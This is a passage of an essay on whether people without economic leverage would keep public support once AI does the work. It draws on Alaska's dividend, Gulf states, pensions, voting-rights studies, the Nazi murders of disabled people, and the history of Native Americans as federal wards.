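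A serving state senator, Bill Wielechowski, and two former legislators sued. Alaska's constitution forbids the state to earmark revenue for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted each legislature to decide for itself how to spend public money. Wielechowski argued that the 1976 amendment had made an exception for the fund's income, so the state should pay the dividend automatically. In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court held that the exception covers money going into the fund but not income coming out. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

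It has not competed very well.

| Year | Payment | Part labelled energy relief |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | |
| 2017 | $1,100 | |
| 2018 | $1,600 | |
| 2019 | $1,606 | |
| 2020 | $992 | |
| 2021 | $1,114 | |
| 2022 | $3,284 | $662 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $298 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 |

The 2025 dividend of $1,000 was the smallest ever after inflation (KMXT, *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025), although the governor had proposed about $3,900. Prices have more than tripled since 1982, so $1,000 now buys less than a third of what the first dividend did. In 2026 the legislature kept the dividend at $1,000 and added $200 for energy costs (Sabbatini, *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*). The war that has hurt the Gulf also brought Alaska extra oil revenue, and schools were set to receive $115 million of it (Smith, *Alaska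 schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*, 2026).

Alaska's dividend competes with state services for money from the Permanent Fund, which now pays for 50% to 60% of state operations. Alaska has no personal income tax. According to Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025), a $1,000 dividend costs $685 million, more than the budget of any department except education and health. Smaller dividends therefore left Alaskans with less cash but preserved schools and clinics that they would otherwise have had to fund through taxes. The poor lost most, because a $1,000 cut is a larger share of a cannery worker's income than of a surgeon's.

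Voters seem to have some influence. The Juneau Empire noted that legislators had approved larger dividends in election years. From 2021 to 2026, payments averaged about $2,060 in the three election years and $1,140 in the other three. Wars had pushed up the oil price in two of those election years, though, so elections may not explain the whole difference.

### The effect on poverty

The dividend reduces poverty, although it was never meant as a welfare programme. Economists at the University of Alaska estimated that it lifted about 25,000 people out of poverty in 2015, cutting the number of poor Alaskans by about a third (Saport (2017), in *New report from ISER analyzes how PFDs reduce poverty in Alaska*). Berman (2024), in *A rising tide that lifts all boats*, extended the analysis using census records and corrected for children's dividends, which official statistics miss. Since 1990, the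 dividend has reduced the number of poor Alaskans by 20% to 40%. Among rural Indigenous Alaskans, it lowered the poverty rate from 28% to less than 22%. Without it, up to 15% of children would have lived in poor families instead of 10%.

Payments this small can reduce poverty so much because many families are only slightly below the poverty line, and because children get the full amount. In 2015, when the dividend was $2,072, a family of four received nearly $8,300, about a third of the federal poverty line for a family that size. In 2025, a family of four received $4,000, about an eighth of the line. Berman finds that the effect on poverty has weakened somewhat since 2000 as the dividend has lost value.

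### What protects the payments

Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's Permanent Fund, and nobody has spent it, but only a statute protects the dividend. The governor cut the payment below the statute's formula in 2016, and legislators have set the amount themselves since 2017. A public wealth fund for AI income should therefore protect the payment as well as the capital.

Rules about oil money can last even when they are easy to change. Norway's oil fund is worth around $2 trillion, or some $350,000 for each Norwegian, and pays no dividend. The government instead spends about 3% of it a year on public services. An ordinary majority in parliament could change that, but parties of left and right have mostly kept to the rule since 2001. Norway was already a democracy with high taxes and strong unions when it found oil, and its people still supply most of the state's revenue.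 It is a good model for managing a windfall, but we can learn little from it about people who have no leverage.

No court in the Gulf would order an emir to pay his citizens, but they are partly protected by the way the ruling families govern. The political scientist Michael Herb argued in *All in the Family* (1999) that Gulf dynasties survive because the ruler's relatives fill the important ministries and commands, and so share an interest in keeping the family in power. Money alone does not keep a ruler safe, since, as Herb noted, monarchs in Iraq, Libya and Iran fell even though their oil revenue was rising. Fair Observer uses this point against the idea that Gulf citizens have simply been bought off. A family that claims to rule as the father of its people would also be embarrassed to let them go hungry. Embarrassment is weak protection by itself, but the family can feed them at little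 cost.

Gulf citizens also have more leverage than rentier theory implies. They pay almost no income tax and produce little of the oil revenue, but they staff the ministries, airports and security forces. In 2011 the largest pay rises went to soldiers and police. In Kuwait they received 70% to 100%, while other state employees eventually won 25%. The Kuwaiti strikes worked because customs officers and airline staff could withhold work that the state relied on.

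This is a reason for caution about sharing AI wealth through a universal income instead of unneeded office jobs. A universal income would be less wasteful, but its recipients couldn't cause the government trouble by going on strike, as the staff of even an overstaffed ministry can.

Kuwaitis lost one form of leverage in May 2024, when the emir suspended their parliament. It was the most assertive elected parliament in the Gulf and had held up the value-added tax for years. More than two years later, and despite the war, the state still subsidises their food. This is mildly encouraging, but two years is a short time, and Kuwaitis still have leverage through their jobs and their places in the army.

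Bahrain's rulers were closer to the position that a ruler with automated forces might be in. The government recruits many of its police and soldiers abroad, and in March 2011 Saudi Arabia sent troops to help put down the uprising, so the rulers did not have to rely on soldiers who might have refused to fire on their relatives. The protesters got no share of power, but public employees got a 15% pay rise that August, after the worst of the unrest was over. Bahrain's neighbours had promised $10 billion in aid to help pay for such measures. The monarchy evidently chose to support its people even after defeating them, although it had good reason to fear that they would try again.

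## People outside the workforce in rich countries

Rich democracies spend heavily on people who produce little for the market. Most pensioners no longer work, children don't work yet, and some disabled people never will. They can't strike, and unlike Gulf citizens, they don't staff the ministries and airports. Trammell and Ho cite such people as a reason to doubt that transfers must end when labour loses its value, and they are the strongest evidence for that doubt.

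### How much each group receives

Pensions are by far the largest item. In 2023 the average OECD country spent 9.4% of GDP, about a fifth of all government spending, on older people and on survivors such as widows, according to the OECD's *Old-age pensions*. The OECD's *Family and child benefits* puts spending on those benefits at 2% of GDP. Spending on schools was another 3.6% in 2020, according to the German research ministry's table *Expenditure on educational institutions as a percentage of GDP*.

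European Union countries spent €4.6 trillion on social benefits in 2023, and 7.1% of that went on disability, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spent €4.6 trillion on social protection benefits in 2023*. The disability spending was about 1.9% of the EU's GDP.

| Group | Spending | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Older people and survivors | Pensions and care | 9.4% |
| Children | Family benefits | 2.0% |
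| Children | Primary and secondary schools | 3.6% |
| Disabled people (EU only) | Disability benefits | 1.9% |

These add up to almost 17% of GDP, about twelve times the share that would keep everyone on Earth comfortable if the world economy grew a hundredfold.

Pensioners, unlike children, can vote. Most of the countries in these averages have about as many people over 65 as under 20, so an older person receives roughly 1.7 times as much public spending as a child, even counting schools. Including health care would widen the gap, because older people use more of it.

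We can't conclude from this that votes decide who gets what. Most children live with parents who earn a wage, while a pension may be somebody's whole income. Much of the spending on children is also an investment, since governments expect schools to produce workers and taxpayers, and the OECD notes that childcare benefits are associated with higher employment among women. AGI would remove both of these reasons to spend on children. Nobody expects a financial return from supporting an eighty-year-old, so pensioners are the better test of whether people can live well once the economy no longer needs them.

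### Who loses when money is short

Public debt has reached around 110% of GDP across the OECD, and 89% of member countries are making savings in social protection or health care in 2025 and 2026, according to the OECD's *Restoring Public Finances*. Austria has suspended inflation increases for family benefits for two years, but it still raises pensions of up to €2,500 a month by a percentage and larger ones by a fixed amount. Education's share of government spending fell between 2015 and 2022, according to the OECD's *Key system-level indicators of education finance*, while spending on old age held steady as a share of GDP.

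Pensioners sometimes lose out too. Slovakia, for example, has frozen an annual pension bonus until 2028. But many of the savings come from people who have not yet retired. Denmark will raise its pension age to 70 in 2040, and Belgium will take until 2062 to finish changing how it calculates government employees' pensions.

Britain has cut a weekly disability payment from the equivalent of €112 to €58, but only for new claimants, according to the OECD's *Unemployment, sickness and disability benefits*. The government had planned deeper cuts, including some that would have affected people already on benefits, but dropped them after more than a hundred of its own MPs threatened to rebel. People who will become disabled in 2030 don't know it yet, so they have no reason to write to an MP about the cut today.

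Pensioners' votes protect them less when their government depends on lenders who don't need those votes. After 2010 the Greek government relied on loans from other European countries and the International Monetary Fund, and it cut pensions repeatedly because its lenders insisted. Even so, Greece's pension spending remained among the highest in the OECD, at over 15% of GDP, partly because the economy had shrunk by about a quarter.

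### Why taxpayers pay

Taxpayers have a selfish reason to support pensions, since they expect to grow old. Suppose that people work from 20 to 65 and then draw a pension of $20,000 a year for twenty years. OECD countries have 33 people over 65 for every 100 of working age, so if everyone of working age paid equally, each would pay $6,600 a year. A 50-year-old would pay another $99,000 before retiring and then collect $400,000. A 20-year-old would pay $297,000 and also come out ahead, if we ignore interest and the chance of dying early.

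By 2050 there will be 52 older people for every 100 of working age, according to the OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025). Each worker would then need to pay $10,400 a year towards pensions. People under about 27 would pay in more than they got back, but everyone older would still gain by keeping the system. A country of selfish people could therefore keep paying pensions, as long as each generation trusted the next to do the same.

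The calculation is very different for someone who owns many machines. A worker who earns $50,000 and pays $6,600 gives up 13.2% of their income. An owner who paid the same share of a $100 million income would contribute $13.2 million a year towards a pension of $20,000. A selfish owner of any age would therefore want to abolish the system.

Relatives also provide political support. Adult children vote to keep pensions partly because they would otherwise have to support their parents themselves, and parents vote to fund schools.

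Taxpayers can also see disability benefits as insurance in case an accident or illness disables them. This gives them less reason to support people disabled from birth, since adults already know whether they were born disabled. Some taxpayers will benefit from that support because they will have a disabled child or grandchild. For the rest, paying for it is closer to pure goodwill.

Pensioners have a further advantage, because they paid in while they worked and many voters think they have earned their pensions. In the dictator games, allocators mostly left money alone when the other player had earned it. People born after AGI arrived would never have paid in, so the owners might see them more as recipients of a gift.

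The law sometimes turns this feeling into an entitlement, but some entitlements are firmer than others. In 1960 the US Supreme Court held, in Flemming v. Nestor, that workers have no contractual right to Social Security, the federal pension. Ephram Nestor had worked for 19 years in jobs covered by the system. The government then deported him for having once been a Communist and stopped his pension. The court allowed it to stop the payments.

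Germany's Constitutional Court has been much more protective. In 2010 it held that human dignity entitles people to enough to live on, and in 2012 it ordered higher payments for asylum seekers, who cannot vote.

### What happened when groups gained political weight

To find out how much votes matter, we need cases where a group quickly gained political weight while its economic position and other people's sympathy for it changed little. Three studies examine cases that come close to this.

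Twenty-nine of the 48 American states had given women at least a partial vote before the Nineteenth Amendment extended it to the whole country in 1920. Grant Miller's *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008) uses the states' different dates to test whether child deaths fell when women gained the vote. They fell by 8% to 15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year. Lawmakers had increased spending on public health, by 36% according to figures that Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018) cite. The money paid for door-to-door campaigns that taught hygiene, such as boiling milk and washing hands.

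Miller (2006), in an earlier draft titled *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History*, tested the possible objection that states gave women the vote because concern for children was already growing. Child mortality showed no unusual change just before the laws, and the effect of suffrage was no different in states that chose it than in states that had to accept it in 1920. Only deaths from infectious diseases such as diphtheria fell, as we would expect if the hygiene campaigns were responsible.

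Politicians were also openly worried about the new voters. In 1921 Congress set aside more than $1 million a year for the health of mothers and babies. A historian whom Miller quotes thought the main reason was "fear of being punished at the polls". Congress let the programme lapse in 1929, after doctors lobbied against it and it became clear that women did not vote as a bloc.

The children could not vote, so this is good evidence of what voting relatives can do for people without a vote. Still, Miller estimates in the draft that women's suffrage explains a fairly small part, nearly a tenth, of the enormous fall in child mortality between 1900 and 1930.

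Poor Brazilians had the right to vote in the 1990s, but many of their votes didn't count. Voters had to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot, and 23% of adults could not read or write a simple note. Officials then introduced electronic voting machines to speed up the count. The machines showed a photograph of the chosen candidate and warned people who were about to make a mistake.

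In 1998 Brazil had only enough electronic voting machines for municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, compared municipalities just above and just below that cutoff. He found that the machines reduced uncounted votes by more than 10% of turnout, and that the effect was larger where more people were illiterate.

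State governments pay for much of Brazil's public health care, so Fujiwara then compared states. In a state where 70% of voters lived in the larger municipalities, that 70% got the voting machines in 1998 and the other 30% got them in 2002. In a state where only 30% lived in such places, most voters got them in 2002. Health spending grew faster in the first kind of state after 1998 and in the second kind after 2002. Some other cause is unlikely to have switched direction at the same time.

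Fujiwara estimates that about a tenth of Brazilian voters gained an effective vote, and that this raised the states' health spending by 34% over eight years. Among mothers who had not finished primary school, the share with at least seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, from an average of 33%. The share of their babies born underweight fell by half a percentage point, from 7.7%. Nothing similar happened among more educated mothers.

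Growing sympathy for the poor is an unlikely explanation, because even the machine's chief designer was surprised that it reduced uncounted votes. *Free or fair elections* reports that the machines also prevented a common kind of fraud, in which officials added votes during the count, so part of the benefit may have come from cleaner elections. Fujiwara found little evidence of this, and in either case the poor gained because their votes counted for more.

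The third study is about Black Americans in the South. Southern states had used literacy tests since the 1890s to keep them from voting, and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 abolished the tests. Between 1964 and 1968, Black registration rose from 33.8% to 56.5% in the states that had used the tests. In the other southern states it rose from 60% to 71.4%.

*Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington, 2012) found that states that had just lost their literacy tests shifted more money toward counties with larger Black populations than states that had no tests did. Over the next decade and a half, this extra shift gave the average county in a literacy-test state 12.4% more state money per person. Nearly three-quarters of such money went to education. The published version of the study put the gain at 16.4% over twenty years, according to Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American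 elections* (2015).

Black voters got this money mostly from white politicians, since the South had no Black governors and very few Black state legislators. George Wallace promised "Segregation forever!" when he became governor of Alabama in 1963. By 1971, when Alabama had many more Black voters, he said in another inaugural speech that the state belonged to Black and white people alike. Some politicians may have had a change of heart, but the timing suggests that most wanted Black votes.

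When southern states took the vote away from Black men in the late nineteenth century, spending on Black schools fell sharply. Equitable Growth's *Voting rights equal economic progress* finds that the Voting Rights Act raised Black workers' wages and that the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling weakening the Act may be starting to undo this. The higher wages mean that Black southerners' economic position also changed somewhat, but Cascio and Washington's result held up when they allowed for changes in local need.

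All three studies measure what extra votes added to the provision a group already had, so they don't show how much would be left if everyone lost the vote. Before the poor in Brazil gained effective votes, states were already spending about three-quarters as much on health as they did afterwards. Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin argued in a 2004 paper, cited by Fujiwara, that democracies and autocracies have similar policies. Even if they are right, that would not show that people without any leverage are safe, because autocrats still need workers and soldiers and fear revolt.

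### The murder of disabled people in Nazi Germany

Between 1939 and 1945, Nazi Germany murdered disabled people whom earlier governments had housed and fed. Most of the victims lived in institutions, many could not work, and nobody in Germany could vote the government out. For years the Nazis had described such people as a burden. They told Germans on one poster that a person with a hereditary illness cost the community 60,000 Reichsmarks over a lifetime, and school textbooks included arithmetic problems about the cost of asylums.

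In October 1939 Hitler signed an authorisation for doctors to kill patients they judged incurable, and backdated it to 1 September, the day the war began. The programme is now known as T4, after its Berlin address, Tiergartenstrasse 4. Institutions had to report on a form what work each patient could do and whether anybody visited regularly. Doctors used the forms to choose who would die, usually without having met the patients. Staff at six killing centres murdered about 70,000 people with gas between January 1940 and August 1941. In a separate programme, doctors and nurses killed disabled children, mainly with drugs or by starving them.

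The organisers calculated that these 70,000 deaths would save about 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years. By that estimate, keeping the victims alive would have cost less than 0.1% of Germany's output each year, but the low cost did not protect them.

The cost was partly a pretext. The Nazis believed that disabled people weakened the German race, and had already forcibly sterilised hundreds of thousands of people. An indifferent ruler would not share that hatred, but might well want the hospital beds for wounded soldiers, as the Nazi government also did.

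A few people tried to stop the killing. Lothar Kreyssig, a guardianship judge in Brandenburg, noticed in 1940 that many of his wards were dying. He forbade hospitals to hand over any more of them and accused a senior Nazi official of murder. The justice minister showed him Hitler's authorisation for the killing, and the ministry later forced him to retire.

Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, had more success. By 1941 rumours had spread widely because families kept receiving urns and implausible death notices. On 3 August Galen denounced the murders from the pulpit, and people secretly copied the sermon and passed it around Germany. Hitler ordered a halt to the gassings three weeks later. Public anger was probably an important reason, although the programme had also roughly reached its original target.

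Galen's sermon appealed to the same motive that supports pensions. The bishop warned that if the state could kill people for being unproductive, injured workers, the old and badly wounded soldiers would be next. The regime was at war and needed Catholics to fight and work for it. Some officials wanted to hang Galen, but Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, feared that the government would then lose the whole region's support for the rest of the war. Hanging him would have been much less risky for a regime with automated factories and weapons.

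The protest stopped only the part of the killing that had become public. The murder of children continued without a break. From 1942 hospital staff again killed adults in large numbers, this time by overdose and starvation. The killings were spread across many institutions, which made the deaths easier to pass off as natural. At Kaufbeuren in Bavaria, staff murdered a child three weeks after Germany had surrendered. Historians estimate that about 250,000 disabled people died in all, including people in occupied countries.

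Third-party enforcers need leverage of their own and a way to keep finding out what is happening. Kreyssig knew about the murders but had no leverage. The churches and the public had some leverage, but after 1941 they found it harder to learn about the murders they were protesting against.

Democracies have also badly neglected disabled people whom the public could not see. At Willowbrook, a New York state institution for people with intellectual disabilities, more than 5,000 residents lived in filthy, overcrowded wards, and budget cuts in the early 1970s left them with even fewer staff. A television reporter filmed the wards in 1972, and the residents' parents sued. In 1975 the state agreed in a court settlement to move most residents into small homes in the community. The residents could not have won this themselves, but their parents had votes, a free press and a court that the state obeyed.

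### If a few owners did the paying

If a small group owned the machines, controlled the police and never expected to need support, votes would not influence them unless an elected government could still make them pay for other people's support. They would also have no reason to fund public support as insurance for themselves. They might insure one another against losing their fortunes, but they would not include anyone else. They would look after their own relatives, who would be a tiny part of the population.

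Legal entitlements might last longer, because institutions change slowly and owners would probably still want courts to settle their disputes with each other. But a court can enforce a right to a minimum income only if those in power obey it, and in Kreyssig's case they ignored German law even though it was on his side.

That leaves goodwill, and it is hard to say how much of today's 17% of GDP depends on it. The lifelong support that rich countries give people disabled from birth is probably the most encouraging evidence of goodwill, since few taxpayers can expect to need it. But many recipients have relatives who vote, and foreigners, who have no vote, get far less.

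More than 200 million people over 65 live in OECD countries, and most are reasonably comfortable although they no longer work. I think this refutes the idea that people must be economically useful to live well. If elected governments kept control of the owners of AI, everybody else could live much as pensioners do now.

But today's pensioners have the support of a large working population that pays for pensions and expects to receive them. Once machines did the work, the people paying would no longer be the ones who later receive the payments. Nearly every voter would want the payments to continue, but the few people paying for them would have no selfish reason to agree.

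## Native Americans as wards of the United States

In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagines rational creatures who live among us but cannot "make us feel the effects of their resentment", however badly we provoke them. He thinks that humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us. They could keep their possessions only with our permission, and only our "compassion and kindness" would limit what we took.

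Hume reaches this conclusion because he thinks the rules of justice bind people only where the rules are useful. People respect property and keep promises because everybody does better when everyone follows those rules. If there were so much of everything that nobody could run short, nobody would bother with property. If one side were so strong that it lost nothing by taking what it wanted, it would have no use for the rules either.

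Hume thought animals were in this position. He added that Europeans' superiority over the Indians of America had "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" towards them, and to abandon justice and even humanity. He reported this belief without endorsing it. But the example is a difficulty for the part of his theory that relies on kindness where justice doesn't apply, since the Europeans had shown the Indians neither.

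The political philosopher Brian Barry objected in 1978 that we normally think justice matters most where power is very unequal. If Hume were right, a conqueror could cancel his obligations by finishing the conquest. This is a strong objection to Hume's account of what the powerful owe, but it doesn't show what they will do, which also matters to people without leverage. The United States is a good case to study because its government took on the legal role of guardian to Native Americans nearly two centuries ago and still holds it.

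### From treaty partners to wards

Native American tribes had plenty of leverage at first, because European powers and then the United States wanted them as allies and feared them as enemies. According to the National Tribal Budget Formulation Workgroup's *The Federal Trust Responsibility to Tribal Nations* (2025), the United States signed nearly 400 treaties and agreements with them. The tribes gave up land and often promised peace, and in return the government promised benefits such as annual payments, tools, schools and doctors.

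In the late 1820s, Georgia passed laws to divide up the Cherokee's land, annul their laws and stop Indians from testifying against white people in court. The Cherokee had treaties guaranteeing their territory, but President Andrew Jackson told them he had no power to protect them from Georgia. They then asked the Supreme Court to stop the state.

In *Cherokee Nation v. State of Georgia* (1831), the Supreme Court ruled that the Cherokee were not a foreign state and so could not bring their case there. Chief Justice John Marshall called tribes "domestic dependent nations" and compared their relation to the United States to that of "a ward to his guardian". An ordinary ward can complain to a court about a bad guardian, but the Court refused to hear the Cherokee's case in the same ruling that compared them to wards.

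A year later, in a case brought by a missionary, the court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country. The ruling made little difference, because in 1838 federal soldiers forced the Cherokee to move west. Historians usually estimate that about 4,000 of some 16,000 died.

Over the following decades, the comparison to wards became a legal system. The government held tribal land in trust, meaning that it legally owned the land but was supposed to manage it for the tribe's benefit. It also collected and kept the rents and royalties. Congress stopped making treaties with tribes in 1871, by which time most could no longer offer much resistance.

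Existing treaties also became less secure. The Kiowa and Comanche had a treaty that required the consent of three-quarters of their adult men before they gave up any more land. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court let Congress take the land without that consent and said judges had to presume Congress was acting in good faith towards its wards.

### How the wards lost their land

In 1887 Congress passed the General Allotment Act, which let the president break up reservations that tribes had owned in common. Each head of a family typically received 160 acres, which the government would hold in trust for 25 years. The government could buy the land left over and open it to settlers. If 1,000 families lived on a reservation of 500,000 acres, for example, they would get 160,000 acres between them and the other 340,000 would be "surplus".

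The families often lost their own plots as well. Once the trust period ended, the owner could sell the land and had to pay tax on it. Many owners had little cash, so they sold cheaply or lost the land over unpaid taxes. Under federal guardianship, the land held by tribes and their members fell by nearly two-thirds, from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy.

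Many supporters of allotment were reformers who thought that owning private farms would make Native Americans prosperous and independent. Settlers and railways wanted the land. In 1880 a minority of the House committee considering an earlier bill had warned that the benefits to Indians were a pretext for getting at their land. Both groups supported the same law, and the reformers' good intentions did not keep families from losing their farms. The wards had no vote on it. Congress did not make all Native Americans citizens until 1924, and some states kept them from voting for decades after that.

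### The Osage

Of the groups in this history, the Osage came closest to living on a generous universal income. They had bought their reservation, in what is now Oklahoma, with money from the sale of their land in Kansas, which gave them a better bargaining position than most tribes. When Congress divided their land in 1906, they kept the oil and gas beneath it in common ownership. Each of the 2,229 people on the tribal roll got a headright, an equal share of the oil and gas income.

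Oil made the Osage, for a while, among the richest people per head in the world. The tribe took in about $30 million in 1923, and by the middle of the decade a single headright paid around $13,000 a year, several times what a skilled worker earned. Families who had inherited headrights from relatives received more.

But many Osage could not spend the money freely. County courts appointed guardians for those whom officials considered incompetent, mostly on the basis of ancestry. As David Grann describes in *Killers of the Flower Moon* (2017), people with only Osage ancestors nearly always got a guardian, while people with some white ancestors rarely did. The guardians were usually local white lawyers and businessmen. In 1921 Congress also allowed adults it classed as "restricted" only $1,000 a quarter, however much their headrights earned.

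A guardian could charge fees, lend the ward's money to friends, or make the ward buy from the guardian's own shop at inflated prices. One government study estimated that guardians had stolen at least $8 million directly from their wards by 1925.

Some people killed Osage for the money from their headrights. Restricted Osage could not sell their headrights, but their heirs, including white husbands, could inherit them. William Hale, a rich cattleman, had a nephew who had married an Osage woman, Mollie Burkhart. Hale arranged the murders of her relatives so that their headrights would pass to her and eventually to his nephew. A gunman shot one of her sisters in 1921, and a bomb killed another in 1923.

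Investigators counted at least two dozen murders in the early 1920s, and Grann argues that there were many more. Local officials were little help, since some of them were involved and others profited from the guardianships. The tribe asked for federal agents and paid much of the cost of the investigation. In 1925 Congress stopped people with no Indian ancestry from inheriting headrights from tribe members who were at least half Osage. A jury finally convicted Hale in 1929.

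The philosopher Philip Pettit's concept of domination fits this case well. In *Republicanism* (1997), he imagines a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. Pettit argues that the slave is still not free, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and the slave has to stay in his favour. He defines domination as having the power to interfere in another person's life at will, whether or not that power is ever used. A check on the master that the slave could rely on would end the domination.

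Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that the likelihood of interference is what matters. If the master will almost certainly stay kind, his power does the slave very little harm. This is a fair point about food and housing, since a person whom a master feeds for life eats as well as one with a right to be fed. But small risks add up over time. If a guardian has a 2% chance of turning bad each year, the chance of 50 years without trouble is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Guardians also die, and a good one's successor may be bad.

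The Osage had wealth but did not control it. Some presumably had honest guardians and lived very well, like the slave with the kind master. Others with the same income and legal position lost their money or their lives. Pettit's distinction explains why their income did not make them safe, but not why it put them in more danger. A guardian has more reason to rob a rich ward than a poor one, who is merely a cost. The same would be true of people who lived as wards of AI systems if their assets were useful to the guardian.

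Control over their own money would not have fully protected the Osage, because swindlers also cheated those who had no guardian. The rule against selling headrights stopped people from parting with them cheaply, as many Russians did with their vouchers in the 1990s. But it also made marriage and inheritance the main ways for an outsider to get one. A share in AI wealth that people cannot sell would therefore need careful rules about who inherits it.

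### Elouise Cobell's lawsuit

The government managed the income from land it still held in trust for individual Native Americans. The Interior Department leased the land for grazing, logging or drilling, collected the payments and was supposed to pass them on through individual accounts.

This became harder with every generation, because heirs inherited shares of a plot without dividing it. If every owner had four children, a plot would have 64 owners after three generations, and rent of $640 a year would come to $10 each. Some real plots had hundreds of owners. The department lost many of the records, and for much of the twentieth century it could not say how much it was holding or for whom.

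Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet Nation in Montana, sued the federal government in 1996 on behalf of about 300,000 account holders. A federal judge held two cabinet secretaries in contempt for failing to produce documents, and ruled in 1999 that the government had breached its duty as trustee. The dispute over how much it should pay took another ten years to settle. The plaintiffs at one stage asked for $47 billion. In 2008 a different judge awarded them $456 million, but an appeals court threw out the award.

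In December 2009 the government agreed to pay $3.4 billion. About $1.4 billion went to account holders, many of whom got around $1,800. Another $1.9 billion was set aside to buy small shares in divided plots and return the land to tribes. Congress approved the deal in 2010. Cobell died the following year, before the first cheques went out. The government also settled with more than a hundred tribes over its management of their money and resources. In one of these settlements, in 2011, it paid the Osage $380 million.

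This counts as real enforcement, because a small and mostly poor group of people took their guardian to court and won $3.4 billion. They succeeded because the guardian obeyed its own judges and had taken on a definite duty to keep accounts. They still waited about a century, and nobody will ever know whether the money was close to what they had lost.

### What the duty can enforce now

The government's duties to tribes are much harder to enforce when they are unwritten. The clearest recent example is *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023), a Supreme Court case about water.

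In the 1860s the US army burned the Navajo's fields and stores, starved most of them into surrender and marched them hundreds of miles to a barren camp called Bosque Redondo. The water was bad, the crops failed and about 2,000 people died there in four years. By 1868 the government wanted to move them again, and it sent General William Sherman to persuade them to settle somewhere new. The Navajo negotiator, Barboncito, refused to go anywhere but home. Sherman realised that the Navajo would gradually drift away from the camp if he left them there, so even these captives had a little leverage.

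The treaty the Navajo signed gave them a reservation on part of their old land. The government promised to build schools, provide teachers for at least ten years and supply seeds and tools for up to three years. The Navajo promised not to go to war again.

The Navajo reservation now covers more than 17 million acres and borders the Colorado River, but nobody has worked out how much of the river's water belongs to the tribe. Justice Neil Gorsuch, citing the tribe's complaint, wrote that Navajo people use around 7 gallons a day for all their household needs, less than a tenth of what the average American household uses. In some parts of the reservation, as many as 91% of households lack access to water.

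The Navajo sued to make the government assess their water needs and draw up a plan to meet them, but lost five to four in the Supreme Court. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the government owes a tribe enforceable duties "only to the extent it expressly accepts those responsibilities". The treaty had detailed provisions on schools and seeds but none on finding water. Kavanaugh accepted that the Navajo had a right to use water on their reservation and that the government may not interfere with it. But he concluded that the government does not have to help them get the water, just as it does not have to farm their land.

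Gorsuch and the other three dissenters thought the majority misread the request. The government admits that it holds some water rights in trust for the Navajo, and a trustee should at least be able to say what it holds. Gorsuch also recounted that the Navajo tried in 1961 to join an earlier lawsuit over the river because they thought the government was neglecting their interests. The government opposed them, saying it already represented several tribes. The court kept the Navajo out and the government never claimed any of the river for them, so they were worse off than if they had had no guardian and could have spoken for themselves.

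Kavanaugh answered that Congress can help if it wants to, and that it has authorised billions of dollars for water projects on the reservation. But Arizona, Nevada and Colorado all joined the case against the Navajo to protect their own water supplies, and they have far more votes in Congress. Justice Clarence Thomas would have gone further than the majority. He argued that the idea of a general trust relationship, which lawyers usually trace to Marshall's 1831 remark about wards, has no real basis in the Constitution.

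### Health care and length of life

Health care is probably the most important service the federal government still provides under its trust duty. The Indian Health Service (IHS), which serves 2.8 million people according to Native News Online, runs or funds hospitals and clinics across the country. Its patients do not pay for care.

The Indian Health Service (IHS) has always had much less to spend than other public health programmes. The National Indian Health Board's *2015 IHS Expenditures Per Capita Compared to Other Federal Health Care Spending* put IHS spending at $3,136 per user in 2015, when national health spending was $8,517 per person. By 2017 the IHS figure was a little over $4,000, less than a third of what Medicare, the programme for older and disabled Americans, spent per member (Axios, 2018). More recently, Native News Online still put it at around $4,000, less than half of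 what Medicaid, the programme for poor Americans, spends on each person it covers. National spending has risen to about $15,000 per person.

These comparisons exaggerate the gap somewhat. More than a million Native Americans also have Medicaid or similar public insurance, and some have private insurance or Medicare. Medicare's members are also older and need more treatment. But the federal auditor, GAO, notes that IHS patients have higher rates of diabetes, alcoholism and accidental death, and that the service cannot pay for all the outside care its patients need.

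Tribal leaders in the National Tribal Budget Formulation Workgroup estimate that the IHS needs $73 billion in 2027, about ten times the $7.1 billion it received in 2024. Their estimate calls for some caution because they are the ones asking for the money. It comes to about $26,000 for each person the IHS serves, well above the national average, partly because it includes replacing old buildings and catching up on decades of neglected work. Even half the amount would be about five times the 2024 funding.

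The official life tables by Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), in *United States Life Tables, 2024*, show how much shorter Native Americans' lives are.

| At 2024 death rates | Native Americans (non-Hispanic) | All Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 71.1 years | 79.0 years |
| Share who live to 65 | 65% | 84% |
| Deaths before age one, per 1,000 births | 9.2 | 5.5 |

The gap in life expectancy grew during the 2010s. *Life Expectancy of American Indian and Alaska Native Persons* (2025) followed people who had described themselves as Native American in a 2008 census survey, because death certificates often record their race wrongly. Their life expectancy was 4.1 years below the national average in 2008–2010 and 8.0 years below it in 2017–2019. Not all of this is the fault of the IHS, since poverty, remoteness, alcohol and drugs would shorten lives even with excellent hospitals.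 Still, these are poor results for people to whom the government says it owes a special duty of care.

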